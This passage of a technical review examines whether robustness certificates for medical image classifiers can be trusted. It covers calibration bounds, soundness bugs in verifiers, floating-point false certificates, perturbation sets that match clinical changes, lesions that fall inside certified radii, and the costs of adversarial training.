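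$$|A_k(\delta) - P_k(\delta)| \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{Cal}}_k + \varepsilon_k + L_k R.$$

The first term on the right, $\widehat{\mathrm{Cal}}_k$, is the miscalibration measured on unaltered validation images, which must be labeled. The other two terms provide the guarantee.

$L_k R$ is supposed to cover the largest change in confidence that an alteration can cause. A real Lipschitz bound limits the slope everywhere within the radius. Fillioux and colleagues instead compute the slope (the length of the gradient) at each unaltered image and take the steepest one in the bin. They call this a first-order approximation, and it can be far too small. Suppose the classifier's confidence in "disease" is $1/(1+e^{-50t})$, where $t$ is the signed distance from the boundary between the two classes. At a confidence of 0.99 the slope is only about 0.5, so the estimate lets confidence drop by at most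 0.05 within a radius of 0.1. But confidence can drop to 0.40 within that radius, which changes the predicted class. Taking the steepest slope in the bin adds some margin but doesn't make the estimate an upper bound.

The statistical term comes from Hoeffding's inequality again:

$$\varepsilon_k = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}},$$

where $m_k$ is the number of images in the bin and α, the permitted error probability, is 0.05. With 100 images the term is 0.14 and with 20 it is 0.30. Some bins held so few images that the researchers used one common value for all of them. A common value is too small for the smallest bins unless it is larger than necessary for the rest. The inequality also requires the validation images and the later ones to be independent draws from the same population, which a hospital with a different camera or different patients can't take for granted.

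This step has a further gap, because Hoeffding's inequality limits only sampling error, whereas $A_k(\delta)$ can also fall when an attack flips answers. If $L_k$ were a true bound, an attack couldn't flip answers in bins with confidence above one half, because the reported class would keep more than half of the probability. In a task with many classes, though, the leading class may have a confidence of only 0.4, and an attack could then flip many answers in the bin without violating the limit on confidence.

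Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 medical image tasks with four networks, three of them vision transformers. They used random noise and four standard attacks, with $R$ at 0.1, and measured coverage, the share of bins whose measured miscalibration stayed within the bound. On data resembling the validation images, coverage was between 0.90 and 0.99, compared with between a third and just under a half for two simpler methods that took the miscalibration of altered validation images as the limit. Still, three of the attacks pushed 9% to 10% of bins over the bound in the two smaller transformers, although the statistical term allows for only 5%. Attacks designed to break the bound might push more bins over it.

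Coverage fell on three sets of organ images whose training and test data differ. For the transformers it was often 0.6 or higher, and at best 0.93. For ResNet-18, an older type of network, it dropped from 0.95–0.99 to 0.23–0.57, so at worst more than three-quarters of the bins broke a bound that the paper calls certified. The bounds also looked tighter on these data, but the researchers caution that this is no real advantage, because it arises from a sampling assumption that does not hold here.

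Where the bounds hold, they are wide. On data like the validation images, the average gap between the bound and the measured miscalibration was roughly 0.3 to 0.6. If a bin has an average confidence of 90% and a bound of 0.4, anywhere from 50% to 100% of its answers could be correct. A clinician would learn little from that range about whether to trust a result given with 90% confidence. Fillioux and colleagues present the work as an exploratory first step, which seems right.

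### Differences between training runs

A strict proof for one frozen network stays valid even if the vendor trains another. Le and Cao found that the share of certified images varied between digit classifiers, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. This variation matters for the separate claim that a training method produces robust classifiers. In the 11 papers they examined that propose such methods, the largest improvements ranged from about 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

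Le and Cao repeated the experiment with ten networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation was 0.2 points for accuracy and between 4.9 and 11.8 points for the share of certified images, depending on the radius. The certified share varied less than it did for the digits.

They then tested whether networks that did well on some images also did well on others, by splitting the 100 test images into halves and comparing each network's results on the two. For the digit classifiers the correlation was at least 0.97, so some networks were consistently easier to certify than others. For the frost classifiers it was as low as 0.31 at one radius, though with only ten networks and 50 images per half, chance could account for much of that low figure. Even so, a vendor that trains ten retinal classifiers, keeps the one with the most certificates and quotes that same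 count to customers will probably overstate its result. Counting certificates on a fresh set of images would correct for this.

### Errors in the certifier's code and arithmetic

Everything so far assumes that the certifier is sound, meaning it never certifies an input whose output can change within the perturbation set. The code that implements a sound method can still have bugs. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for 8 of the 13 tools in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such error, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955.

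Such counts probably miss some errors, because the correct outcome is usually unknown when only one tool reports a proof and no other finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, avoided this problem by training 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find. Any proof for one of those cases had to be false. Three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou, produced false proofs. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the error came from a library that both use. It handled average-pooling layers, which replace each patch of values with its mean, as if the patches always sat exactly side by side. The developers have since corrected the error. A vendor that had checked one of these two tools against the other would have missed it, because the shared library made both wrong in the same way.

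Tobler and colleagues tried to exclude such mistakes by proving their certifier's code correct. In addition to the rescaling bug described earlier, they had found that the older certifier approved any input for which the network gave every class exactly the same score, at any radius. An attacker who knew the network could search for such an input, and the team confirmed that this search works on networks for three image collections. Their own certifier has neither bug, and it calculates in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own.

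The proof is about a network that calculates exactly, but classifiers normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) showed that this rounding can cause the verified certifier to issue false certificates. For ordinary networks, this happened only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are of no practical interest. Murray also searched for false certificates among ordinary test images at the usual radii and found none.

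Murray did find false certificates in deliberately altered networks. In a digit classifier, Murray added one million to every value in the last hidden layer and had the next layer subtract the effect. The two changes practically cancel in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers near one million are a sixteenth apart, so rounding errors exceed small differences between class scores. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the radius that the network classified differently, which made the certificate false. The same change to a network for small colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued. These counts are minimums, since the search may have missed some.

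The danger here comes mainly from a supplier who wants a weak model to pass, or someone who can tamper with the network file. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) misled every verifier they tested by building networks that respond to the order and precision of arithmetic operations, which can differ between computers. If the vendor certifies the retinal classifier on its own machines and the hospital runs it on different hardware, the proof may strictly speaking concern a different function from the one that produces the clinical results.

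Murray's remedy is a certifier that adds a limit on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere within the radius. It rejected every false certificate found in the experiments and lost few valid ones, except on the colour photographs, where measuring the network's rounding in advance recovered most of the loss. A proof assistant has checked the certifier's theory, but the program that applies it is unverified. The organisers of the verification competition have a longer-term goal of requiring every tool to output a proof that other software can check, which would reduce the need to trust each tool's code.

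## Comparing the certified changes with those that occur in clinics

Even a sound certificate from bug-free code covers only the images in its perturbation set. The hospital in the hypothetical retinal example needs to know whether that set covers the changes its own photographs undergo. A camera operator may choose a different exposure, a patient may move, and the archive may compress the file. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of choosing test images. A threat-based test searches everything within some distance of the original image. A priority-based test uses changes that people in the field expect to encounter. The two overlap, but Xian and colleagues warn that images from a distance-based search may not resemble any that a clinic produces.

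They examined more than 50 biomedical models and found that about 31% had no robustness assessment. They propose writing a specification for each task. Their example for software that drafts MRI reports lists scanners from the four largest manufacturers, differences in contrast and resolution, and common imaging artefacts, and it lets the software refuse poor-quality images. The hospital could draw up a similar list for retinal photographs and check whether the vendor's perturbation set covers each item.

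| Change | Does a small-distance set cover it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate tampering | Only alterations smaller than the radius | Control over who can alter images |
| Sensor noise | Only weak noise | Tests on randomly altered copies |
| Exposure | Only slight shifts | A set with a shared brightness variable |
| Blur | Rarely | A set built from a model of blur |
| Rotation | Only tiny angles | A set defined by a range of angles |
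| Compression | Sometimes, if mild | Running the classifier on compressed copies |
| New scanner | No | Labelled images from that scanner |
| Different kind of patient | No | Labelled images from such patients |

### Why ordinary changes are large in pixel terms

Small-distance sets allow each pixel to change separately, as sensor noise does, but even slight noise can move an image outside them because the changes add up over the whole image. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level (of 255) moves it an L2 distance of about 1.5. That is three times the radius of 0.5 at which Hussein and colleagues certified about half of their pathology slides. An L∞ set would need a radius of about five grey levels to contain most of these noisy images, because a few of the many values will deviate by four or five standard deviations.

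Such noise may still leave the diagnosis unchanged. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.25 averages over noise 64 times as strong, so adding noise of one grey level would hardly affect the vote. The certified radius is small because the guarantee has to hold even in the worst direction, and random noise almost never points that way.

Exposure changes are larger. VeriVITAL models differences in display settings and scanner calibration as gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to the same power. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of software that outlines brain tumours on MRI, uses powers of 0.8 and 1.25. These change a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.57 or 0.42, or by about 20 grey levels.

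Rotation is even worse because it moves pixels instead of recolouring them. Turning a 224-pixel-wide photograph by 5° shifts a point at its edge by nearly 10 pixels. A thin blood vessel there moves completely off its old position, so some pixels change by the full contrast between vessel and background. For the same reason, a second photograph of the same eye, taken a few seconds later, would usually lie far outside any small-distance set.

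Compression is easier to check because a program at a given quality setting always produces the same compressed version of a photograph. The hospital can run the classifier on the original and the compressed version and compare the answers, so it doesn't need a proof.

### Encoding a change with shared variables

Verifiers can handle larger changes if a few variables, shared by all the pixels, define the set. A brightness shift needs only one:

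$$x' = x + \beta\mathbf{1}, \qquad -b \le \beta \le b,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is an image made up of ones. The developer puts an extra layer in front of the network to compute $x'$ from β. The verifier then sees a network whose input is a single number instead of 150,528. Pixels that would go below black or above white have to stop at the limit, which takes two extra ReLUs per pixel.

In the two-pixel toy network, the input pixels, 0.6 and 0.4, still differ by 0.2 after any brightness shift $\beta$, so $h_1$ is always 0.2 and the margin is $0.3 + 2\beta$. For shifts of up to $b = 0.14$ in either direction, the margin is at least 0.02, which certifies the image directly. When each pixel could change independently by 0.14, the verifier had to split the problem into cases to reach the same bound.

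This works only if the verifier keeps track of β. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, prove that interval propagation gives exactly the same bounds for a brightness shift as for independent noise of the same size. In the toy network, both lower bounds are −0.26. VeriVITAL's sample code also loses the link between pixels, because for gamma correction it gives each pixel its own range, from its darkest to its brightest version. A certificate from this code covers every gamma-corrected image, but it also covers images in which neighbouring pixels are raised to different powers. No display setting would produce these extra images, and they can make the proof fail even when the classifier is robust to gamma correction.

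A bias field is a smooth variation in brightness across an image. It is common in MRI, where the receiving coils aren't equally sensitive everywhere. Henriksen and Lomuscio multiply the image by one smooth polynomial and add another. If $u$ and $v$ are a pixel's horizontal and vertical positions, each running from 0 to 1, a third-order field is

$$B(u,v) = \sum_{s=0}^{3}\sum_{t=0}^{3} a_{st}\,u^s v^t.$$

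The verifier takes the 16 coefficients $a_{st}$ as its input, and the patient's image becomes part of the fixed weights in the added layer. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021) used this kind of encoding on networks trained on photographs and on MRI scans, the largest of which had 11 million parameters. It appeared four years before the kidney study that Stuart and Duggirala believed to be the first robustness verification on medical images.

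For blur, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, use one variable for its strength. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and the table of weights is called a kernel, $P$. Their method moves gradually from the original image to the fully blurred one, which amounts to

$$x'(z) = (1-z)\,x + z\,(x * P), \qquad 0 \le z \le z_{\max},$$

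where $x * P$ is the blurred image. They tested a network with 11.7 million parameters on 50 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. At full strength, averaging over 3 × 3 pixels left 32 of the 50 certified, and averaging over 9 × 9 pixels left 10. Direction matters too. Under the longest simulated camera shake, 36 of 45 handwritten digits were certified for one direction of movement and only 13 for another. An earlier method covers every possible 3 × 3 kernel with weights between 0 and 1, and it certified no image on any of the networks they tried.

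The formula only approximates real camera shake. At $z = 0.5$ it produces something like a double exposure of the sharp and blurred images, whereas a camera that moves half as far leaves a shorter streak. *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of an industrial wildfire detector, approximates its device more closely. Its developers trained a small network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's own blur model and placed it in front of the detector, with four parameters as the input. The proof applies to the imitation, whose error they consider negligible compared with the sensor's noise. The vendor of the hypothetical retinal classifier could do the same with a camera maker's optical data.

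Rotation needs more preparation because a pixel's value follows an irregular curve as the angle changes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, calculate each pixel's value at a few sample angles and draw one straight line below the samples and another above them. The curve might still cross a line between two samples, so they work out how fast it can change and move the lines far enough apart to prevent this. The verifier then uses the lines, with the angle as its only variable. Dividing the range of angles into smaller pieces makes the lines fit the curve more closely. For handwritten digits turned by up to 30° either way, shrinking the pieces from 6° to 1° raised the certified share from 86% to 98%.

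Researchers certified 65% of 100 colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, for rotations of up to 10° either way, compared with 74% classified correctly without rotation. This took 7.6 seconds per image, compared with about 40 minutes for an earlier method. On a harder collection of photographs with 200 classes, they certified only 18%, and only for rotations of up to 5°. The work comes from aviation, where the aim is to recognise runways during landing.

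Certificates for separate changes don't cover those changes in combination. If a vendor has one certificate for dimming and another for blur, neither covers a photograph that is both dim and blurred, because each applies only to copies with a single change. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) criticises earlier methods for this limitation and introduces one that handles blur-like distortion and independent pixel noise together.

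### A comparison of brightness shifts and pixel noise

In a Vanderbilt University manuscript, *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam (2026) tested both kinds of perturbation set on 28 × 28 pixel medical images. They trained two small networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and two to sort skin lesions into seven classes. For each setting, they ran two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, on 20 correctly classified images, for a total of 640 runs. For one convolutional pneumonia network, the verifiers found 23 counterexamples under brightness shifts and only 1 under pixel noise.

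DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam conclude that a network can pass the standard noise test and still be sensitive to plausible changes in appearance. The sizes of the changes explain much of the contrast, however. These are the results for the two convolutional networks, with 40 runs in each row:

| Network | Largest change, in grey levels | Certified | Counterexample | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
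| Pneumonia | Noise, 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumonia | Noise, 3 | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | Brightness, 5 | 31 | 4 | 5 |
| Pneumonia | Brightness, 10 | 6 | 19 | 15 |
| Skin lesions | Noise, 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Skin lesions | Noise, 5 | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| Skin lesions | Brightness, 5 | 8 | 21 | 11 |
| Skin lesions | Brightness, 10 | 0 | 26 | 14 |

For pneumonia, even the smaller brightness shift was larger than the strongest noise. At equal size, brightness could not have been more dangerous than noise, because moving all pixels together by up to five levels is one way to move each pixel by up to five levels. A noise certificate therefore covers every brightness shift within the same radius, and any brightness counterexample within that radius is also a noise counterexample. A separate brightness set is useful because it can extend much further. For example, a classifier that used only the difference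 between two pixels would be unaffected by any brightness shift that kept both pixels within the range from black to white, but it could still fail under slight noise.

For the skin networks, brightness shifts and noise can be compared at one equal size, five grey levels. On the convolutional network, brightness shifts gave more certificates and more counterexamples than noise, and half as many unknowns. This fits the idea that a single shared variable makes a problem easier to settle, although the manuscript concludes that brightness shifts make verification harder.

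For the other skin network, which is fully connected, the verifiers certified 34 of 40 runs for noise of five levels and found counterexamples in 7 of 40 for a brightness shift of five levels. If both settings used the same images, at least one run must have had both a noise certificate and a brightness counterexample, which is impossible. The manuscript also reports totals of 416 certified runs, 145 counterexamples and 79 unknowns, but its comparison of the two verifiers implies 406, 160 and 74. The numbers are probably reliable enough to show that a shift of ten grey levels can change these small networks' classifications, but not to support finer comparisons.

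If only one variable changes, the hospital might not need a verifier. Shifting a photograph by a whole number of grey levels between −10 and 10 gives 21 versions, and a computer can classify all of them in moments. A proof would additionally cover only the fractional shifts in between. Proofs are more useful when several variables change together, because trying just ten values for each of 16 bias-field coefficients would take $10^{16}$ runs.

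### How large the set should be

A certified set can contain the right kind of change but allow too much or too little of it. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a bias-field benchmark with 16 input parameters, each allowed to change by up to 0.06. Suppose these are the coefficients in the formula for $B(u,v)$. In the corner where $u$ and $v$ are both 1, the changes can add up to 0.96, enough to almost double the brightness or remove nearly all of it. In the opposite corner, the limit is 0.06. Yet the set excludes a steady 10% brightening from left to right, because that requires a coefficient of 0.1 on $u$.

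According to *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025), brightness in MRI commonly varies by 10–20% across an image. The benchmark's set would therefore include fields far stronger than usual and leave out one of the mildest. This is not a flaw in the benchmark, which used ordinary photographs, but a vendor who used the same setting for MRI would certify a classifier against the wrong range of brightness variation.

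Researchers often set the strength of simulated changes without measuring what happens in clinics. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* uses bias fields with peak swings of 30%, 50% and 80%, and its developers chose the upper limits by looking at previews. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) sets five severity levels using a score for how similar two images look. Its list of changes is still useful because, besides noise, blur, compression and rotation, it includes problems specific to each type of imaging, such as streaks from metal implants on CT, shadows on ultrasound and uneven staining of pathology slides.

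The hospital could do better by photographing some eyes twice with its own cameras and measuring how much brightness and sharpness differ between the two photographs of each eye. It could also reject photographs below a minimum quality and have staff retake them, as Xian and colleagues' specification allows. The perturbation set would then have to extend only as far as the worst photograph that passes.

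### Average-case figures

Zhang and colleagues call their alternative to the worst case *probabilistic robustness* and define it as

$$R(x) = P\big(F(x+\delta) = y\big),$$

where $y$ is the image's label and the alteration δ is drawn at random from a stated distribution. Unlike a certificate, this involves the label, so a stable wrong answer counts as a failure.

They tested two standard networks on PathMNIST, a collection of small images of colon tissue in nine classes. The smaller network, ResNet-18, classified 90.68% of unaltered images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 40.20% under motion blur, 66.03% under defocus, and 62.84% or 76.83% under brightness changes, depending on the direction. The larger network, ResNet-50, was more accurate on unaltered images but only slightly more robust under motion blur, at 40.74%.

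Blur harmed the classifier's performance far more than changes in colour did, which suggests that developers should look at blur first. But the paper doesn't state how strong the blur was, so it's hard to judge how serious the drop to 40% is. It would be alarming if the blur were no worse than slight camera shake, but unsurprising if no pathologist could read the blurred image.

Unlike a certificate, average-case figures can be combined with how often a change occurs to estimate how many errors it causes. Suppose 2,000 of the hypothetical hospital's 100,000 photographs are blurred, and the classifier is right on 70% of blurred photographs instead of 92%. The blur then causes about 440 additional errors. The hospital can weigh these errors against the cost of better cameras or more retakes. The estimate depends on the assumed distribution, though. If the blur is milder in the tests than in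 the clinic, there will be more errors than expected.

An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A figure of 40% could mean that every image fails in 60% of its blurred versions, or that 60% of images always fail. In the second case, retaking the photograph with the same shaky camera would not help the patients whose images fail, so the hospital should ask for results per image.

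Random testing can't rule out rare failures either. If a classifier gives the right answer for 3,000 random alterations of an image, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand such alterations would cause an error. That may be enough for accidental changes. A certificate covers every alteration in its set, including rare ones, and doesn't require anyone to know how likely they are.

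### New scanners and different patients

A new camera changes the image in ways that no set around a single photograph can express. It may have a different lens, field of view and colour processing, and no formula turns a photograph from the old camera into the one the new camera would have taken. Stuart and Duggirala cite a pneumonia classifier that did much worse on X-rays from another hospital, possibly because of differences in equipment, image processing or diagnostic practice. Simulated changes can help find weaknesses before a clinic switches equipment. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* applied noise, blur, bias fields and gamma correction to 271 scans, but describes this as a proxy for differences between scanners that can't replace testing on new groups of patients.

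A change in the kind of patient is even further from what a certificate covers, because a photograph of another person's eye is not an altered copy of the first person's photograph.

The vendor may also change the network itself, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits to run it on a cheaper device. A certificate for the original network doesn't cover the compressed one. Tumlin and colleagues use a method that lets the weights vary. For rounding errors of the size that 8-bit storage causes, in one layer of a digit classifier, they proved that 69 of 100 test images would keep their class.

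### Deliberate tampering

An average over random alterations is of little use when someone chooses the alteration deliberately. Worst-case certificates were designed for this situation, and they hold for every alteration within their radius.

The insurer in Finlayson and colleagues' example would gain if the classifier missed disease, while a clinic that earns money from each operation would gain if it found disease that wasn't there. Neither would need to break into a hospital's systems if it already handled the images as part of its work. Finlayson and colleagues base their argument on these incentives and on attacks they ran themselves. Xian and colleagues cite more recent attacks on medical models, including one in which noise in an image triggers an error planted during training. These are research demonstrations and don't establish that anyone has used such an attack on a real patient.

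A real case of tampering might be hard to recognise. If an altered photograph leads the classifier to report "no disease", the result looks like any other missed diagnosis. Counts of known incidents would therefore probably be too low, and the hospital can't estimate how often tampering occurs as it can for blur.

A hospital can check whether a certificate is large enough for a known attack. Finlayson and colleagues' limit of 0.02 per pixel is about five grey levels if values run from 0 to 1. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changes of that size can reach an L2 distance of 7.8, more than 15 times the smoothing radius of 0.5. A certificate at that radius would not rule out the attack, but an L∞ certificate at 0.02 would. If the camera digitally signs each photograph, the hospital can detect any later alteration, whatever its size, but not one made before signing.

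## Checking that the classifier still responds to signs of disease

A certificate large enough to rule out a known attack may also cover images in which a sign of disease has appeared or vanished, and this becomes more likely as the perturbation set grows. The classifier's answer should change for those images, so proving that it stays the same proves that the classifier makes an error.

### A lesion that fits inside the radius

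Take a grey photograph of a healthy retina, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and a copy that also shows a lesion of 5 × 5 pixels, each 0.1 darker than before. The two images differ in 25 pixels, so their L2 distance is

$$\sqrt{25 \times 0.1^2} = 0.5.$$

Suppose this lesion is the only sign of disease and is enough to require a referral. If the classifier correctly reports "no disease" for the first image with a certificate of radius 0.5, the certificate also covers the second image, so the classifier must report "no disease" there too. The certificate then proves a missed diagnosis. Likewise, a certificate of radius 0.5 for a correct "disease" result on the second image proves a false alarm on the first.

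Both images can have correct certificates only if the two certified regions don't overlap, because the classifier would have to give any image in the overlap two different answers. The radii can therefore add up to at most 0.5, for instance 0.25 each. This limit applies to every classifier, regardless of its training. Mangal and colleagues' theorem assumes enough separation between diagnoses, and they accept that robustness and accuracy must trade off without that separation.

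The L∞ distance between the same two images is 0.1, because each lesion pixel changes by that amount. A common L∞ radius for photographs is 4/255, or about 0.016, which is much too small for a certificate on either image to cover the other. In general, a sign of disease with contrast $c$ over $n$ pixels lies at an L2 distance of $c\sqrt{n}$ and an L∞ distance of $c$. An L2 certificate can therefore guarantee the same output with and without a small lesion, and an L∞ certificate can do so for a faint lesion even if it is large.

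| Only sign of disease (grey image) | L2 distance | Within an L2 radius of 0.5? | L∞ distance | Within an L∞ radius of 4/255? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 pixels, contrast 0.1 | 0.50 | Yes, just | 0.1 | No |
| 10 × 10 pixels, contrast 0.04 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.04 | No |
| 20 × 20 pixels, contrast 0.1 | 2.00 | No | 0.1 | No |
| 50 × 50 pixels, contrast 0.015 | 0.75 | No | 0.015 | Yes |

A contrast of 0.015 is about four grey levels, which a human grader might not see either. An L∞ radius of 4/255 probably conflicts with the reference standard only rarely.

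The distances also depend on the image format. If the lesion darkens all three channels of a colour image equally, the L2 distance rises to 0.87. Twenty of the lesions in a grey image would give 2.2. Shrinking the photograph reduces the distance. Going from a width of 224 pixels to 32, a common size in strict proofs, averages each 7 × 7 block into one pixel. A 5 × 5 lesion inside one block then becomes a single pixel with a contrast of 0.05, and its L2 distance drops from 0.5 to 0.05.

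The hospital in the hypothetical retinal example can do this calculation without a verifier. It needs an eye specialist to describe the smallest, faintest finding that should change a result, and can then compare the distance with the vendor's radius. A single tiny lesion often means only mild disease, which needs no referral, so the conflict mainly affects patients near the referral threshold.

### Excessive invariance

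*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of failure in general terms. Networks can be too sensitive to irrelevant changes, as ordinary adversarial examples show, but also too insensitive to relevant ones. The researchers built a photograph classifier that can run in reverse. Its last step uses only some of the numbers computed from an image to decide the class. They combined those numbers from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to produce a new image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.

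They traced the problem partly to the usual training objective. Once a few features predict the training labels well, a network gains little by using the others. A classifier for a disease with several signs could similarly learn the most common sign and ignore a rarer one. But these alterations had no size limit, so they don't show that a certificate of ordinary size would cause such errors.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for alterations within a given radius that, like adding the lesion, change an image's true class but not the classifier's answer. They used handwritten digits because researchers had not achieved strong robustness at large radii on anything else. For each of 100 digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations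 and shifts, and altered the original to resemble it, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic alterations and 88% of the manual ones.

The team tried these images on a network that another group had certified, proving that it classified at least 87% of test images correctly under every alteration up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic alterations, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the people's labels only 63%. On the manual alterations, they matched the people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was mathematically correct, but the certified accuracy included answers that people considered wrong.

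*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) names the two properties separately. "Constant-in-the-ball" robustness, which certified accuracy measures, requires the right answer for the original image and the same answer throughout the set. "Exact-in-the-ball" robustness requires the classifier to match the truth for every image in the set. Patients need the second property, but checking it requires the true diagnosis for every altered image. Gourdeau also reports that no learning method can guarantee it for every possible distribution of inputs, although standard learning theory gives such guarantees for ordinary accuracy.

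A better distance measure would help if it always placed images with the same diagnosis closer together than images with different ones. L2 distance does not, because harmless noise of one grey level moves a 224 × 224 colour image by about 1.5, while the lesion moves it by only 0.87. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a measure without such failures is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had one could diagnose a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

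Training for robustness made the digit classifiers worse at responding to alterations that changed people's answers. When these alterations were limited to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the altered digits, and a network trained to resist attacks of that size agreed on none. Adding rotated and shifted copies to the training data helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method had yet improved resistance to such alterations while keeping resistance to ordinary adversarial examples.

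These results don't carry over directly to a medical classifier. A change of 0.4 is about 100 grey levels, far more than the usual radii for photographs. But a faint lesion has much less contrast than a pen stroke. Tramèr and colleagues also expect the same conflict in any image collection that contains small objects. Whether it arises for a particular disease depends on the size and contrast of its signs, as in the lesion calculation.

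### Expert review and inserted lesions

A verifier can also make the opposite mistake and report a counterexample when the classifier was right to change its answer. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues propose, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), asking an expert which labels are reasonable for the altered image. The counterexample reveals a real fault only if the classifier's answer is not one of those labels.

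The researchers had thousands of images, too many to check by hand, so they used a vote of other classifiers instead. By this standard, 6.9% of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for handwritten digits were false alarms, compared with 1.95% for small colour photographs. The researchers then checked all 695 counterexamples for one digit network themselves and judged 79 (11%) to be false alarms. The vote had missed 44 of these. Medical classifiers trained on similar data might also make the same mistakes as each other, so a vote among them would be a poor replacement for a specialist.

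The team also changed the verifier's search so that it excluded any answer the vote had accepted for the original image. This cut the share of false alarms for that network to 3.2% and raised the number of certified images from 294 to 307. The change suits tasks with many classes, but in a diagnosis with only two it could make the check meaningless, because every classifier passes on a doubtful photograph if an expert accepts both "disease" and "no disease" for it.

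Afzal and colleagues examined only counterexamples, so their method wouldn't find a certificate that hides a lesion. To find one, the hospital needs images in which somebody has deliberately added or removed disease. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) at the US Food and Drug Administration made such images for *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* by creating 1,200 digital breast models and simulating the passage of X-rays through them. Half of the models contained a mass with a radius of 5, 7 or 9 mm and a density 1.0, 1.06 or 1.1 times that of glandular tissue. The simulation also varied breast density and radiation dose, which nobody could ethically do by X-raying the same patient repeatedly.

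As expected, the classifiers in the study detected denser masses more easily and did worse in denser breasts. A classifier whose results didn't improve as the mass became denser would need investigation, even if it had a robustness certificate for every image.

The vendor of the hypothetical retinal classifier could add lesions of known size and contrast to photographs of healthy eyes and record the faintest one that changes the classifier's answer. A certificate puts a lower limit on how faint that lesion can be. If a healthy grey image has a correct certificate of radius $r$, the classifier cannot detect any added lesion for which $c\sqrt{n} \le r$. But lesions painted onto photographs may have artificial edges that make them easier to detect, and even the FDA team's simulation reduces breast tissue to two materials, so the vendor would still need real images of people with early disease.

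### The accuracy cost of robust training

Training for robustness may remove some useful features before anyone tries to certify the classifier. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) studied patterns that help a network classify medical images but that a tiny alteration can turn into evidence for another class. The five tasks came from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images, and covered colon tissue, chest X-rays, retinal cross-sections, organs on CT and breast ultrasound. All images were 32 × 32 pixels.

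To find out whether such patterns carry real information, they altered each training image by at most 4/255 per pixel until a first network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled the image with that class and trained a second network on these altered images. To a specialist, the images would look unchanged but wrongly labelled, so the second network could learn only from the nearly invisible patterns. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was still 59.24% on unaltered colon images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

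The researchers then used adversarial training, which shows a network attacked images during training so that it learns to resist them. They tested the result on ordinary images and on copies altered by noise, blur, compression, contrast changes and other corruptions. These are the balanced accuracies for the two tasks with the largest reported costs:

| Task | Training | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
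|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue (PathMNIST) | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Colon tissue (PathMNIST) | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal cross-sections (OctMNIST) | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal cross-sections (OctMNIST) | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered performance on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It improved results on corrupted images for every task except pneumonia. For pneumonia, even the network trained only on the nearly invisible patterns did well on corrupted X-rays, so a network that is vulnerable to attack doesn't always fail when images change in ordinary ways.

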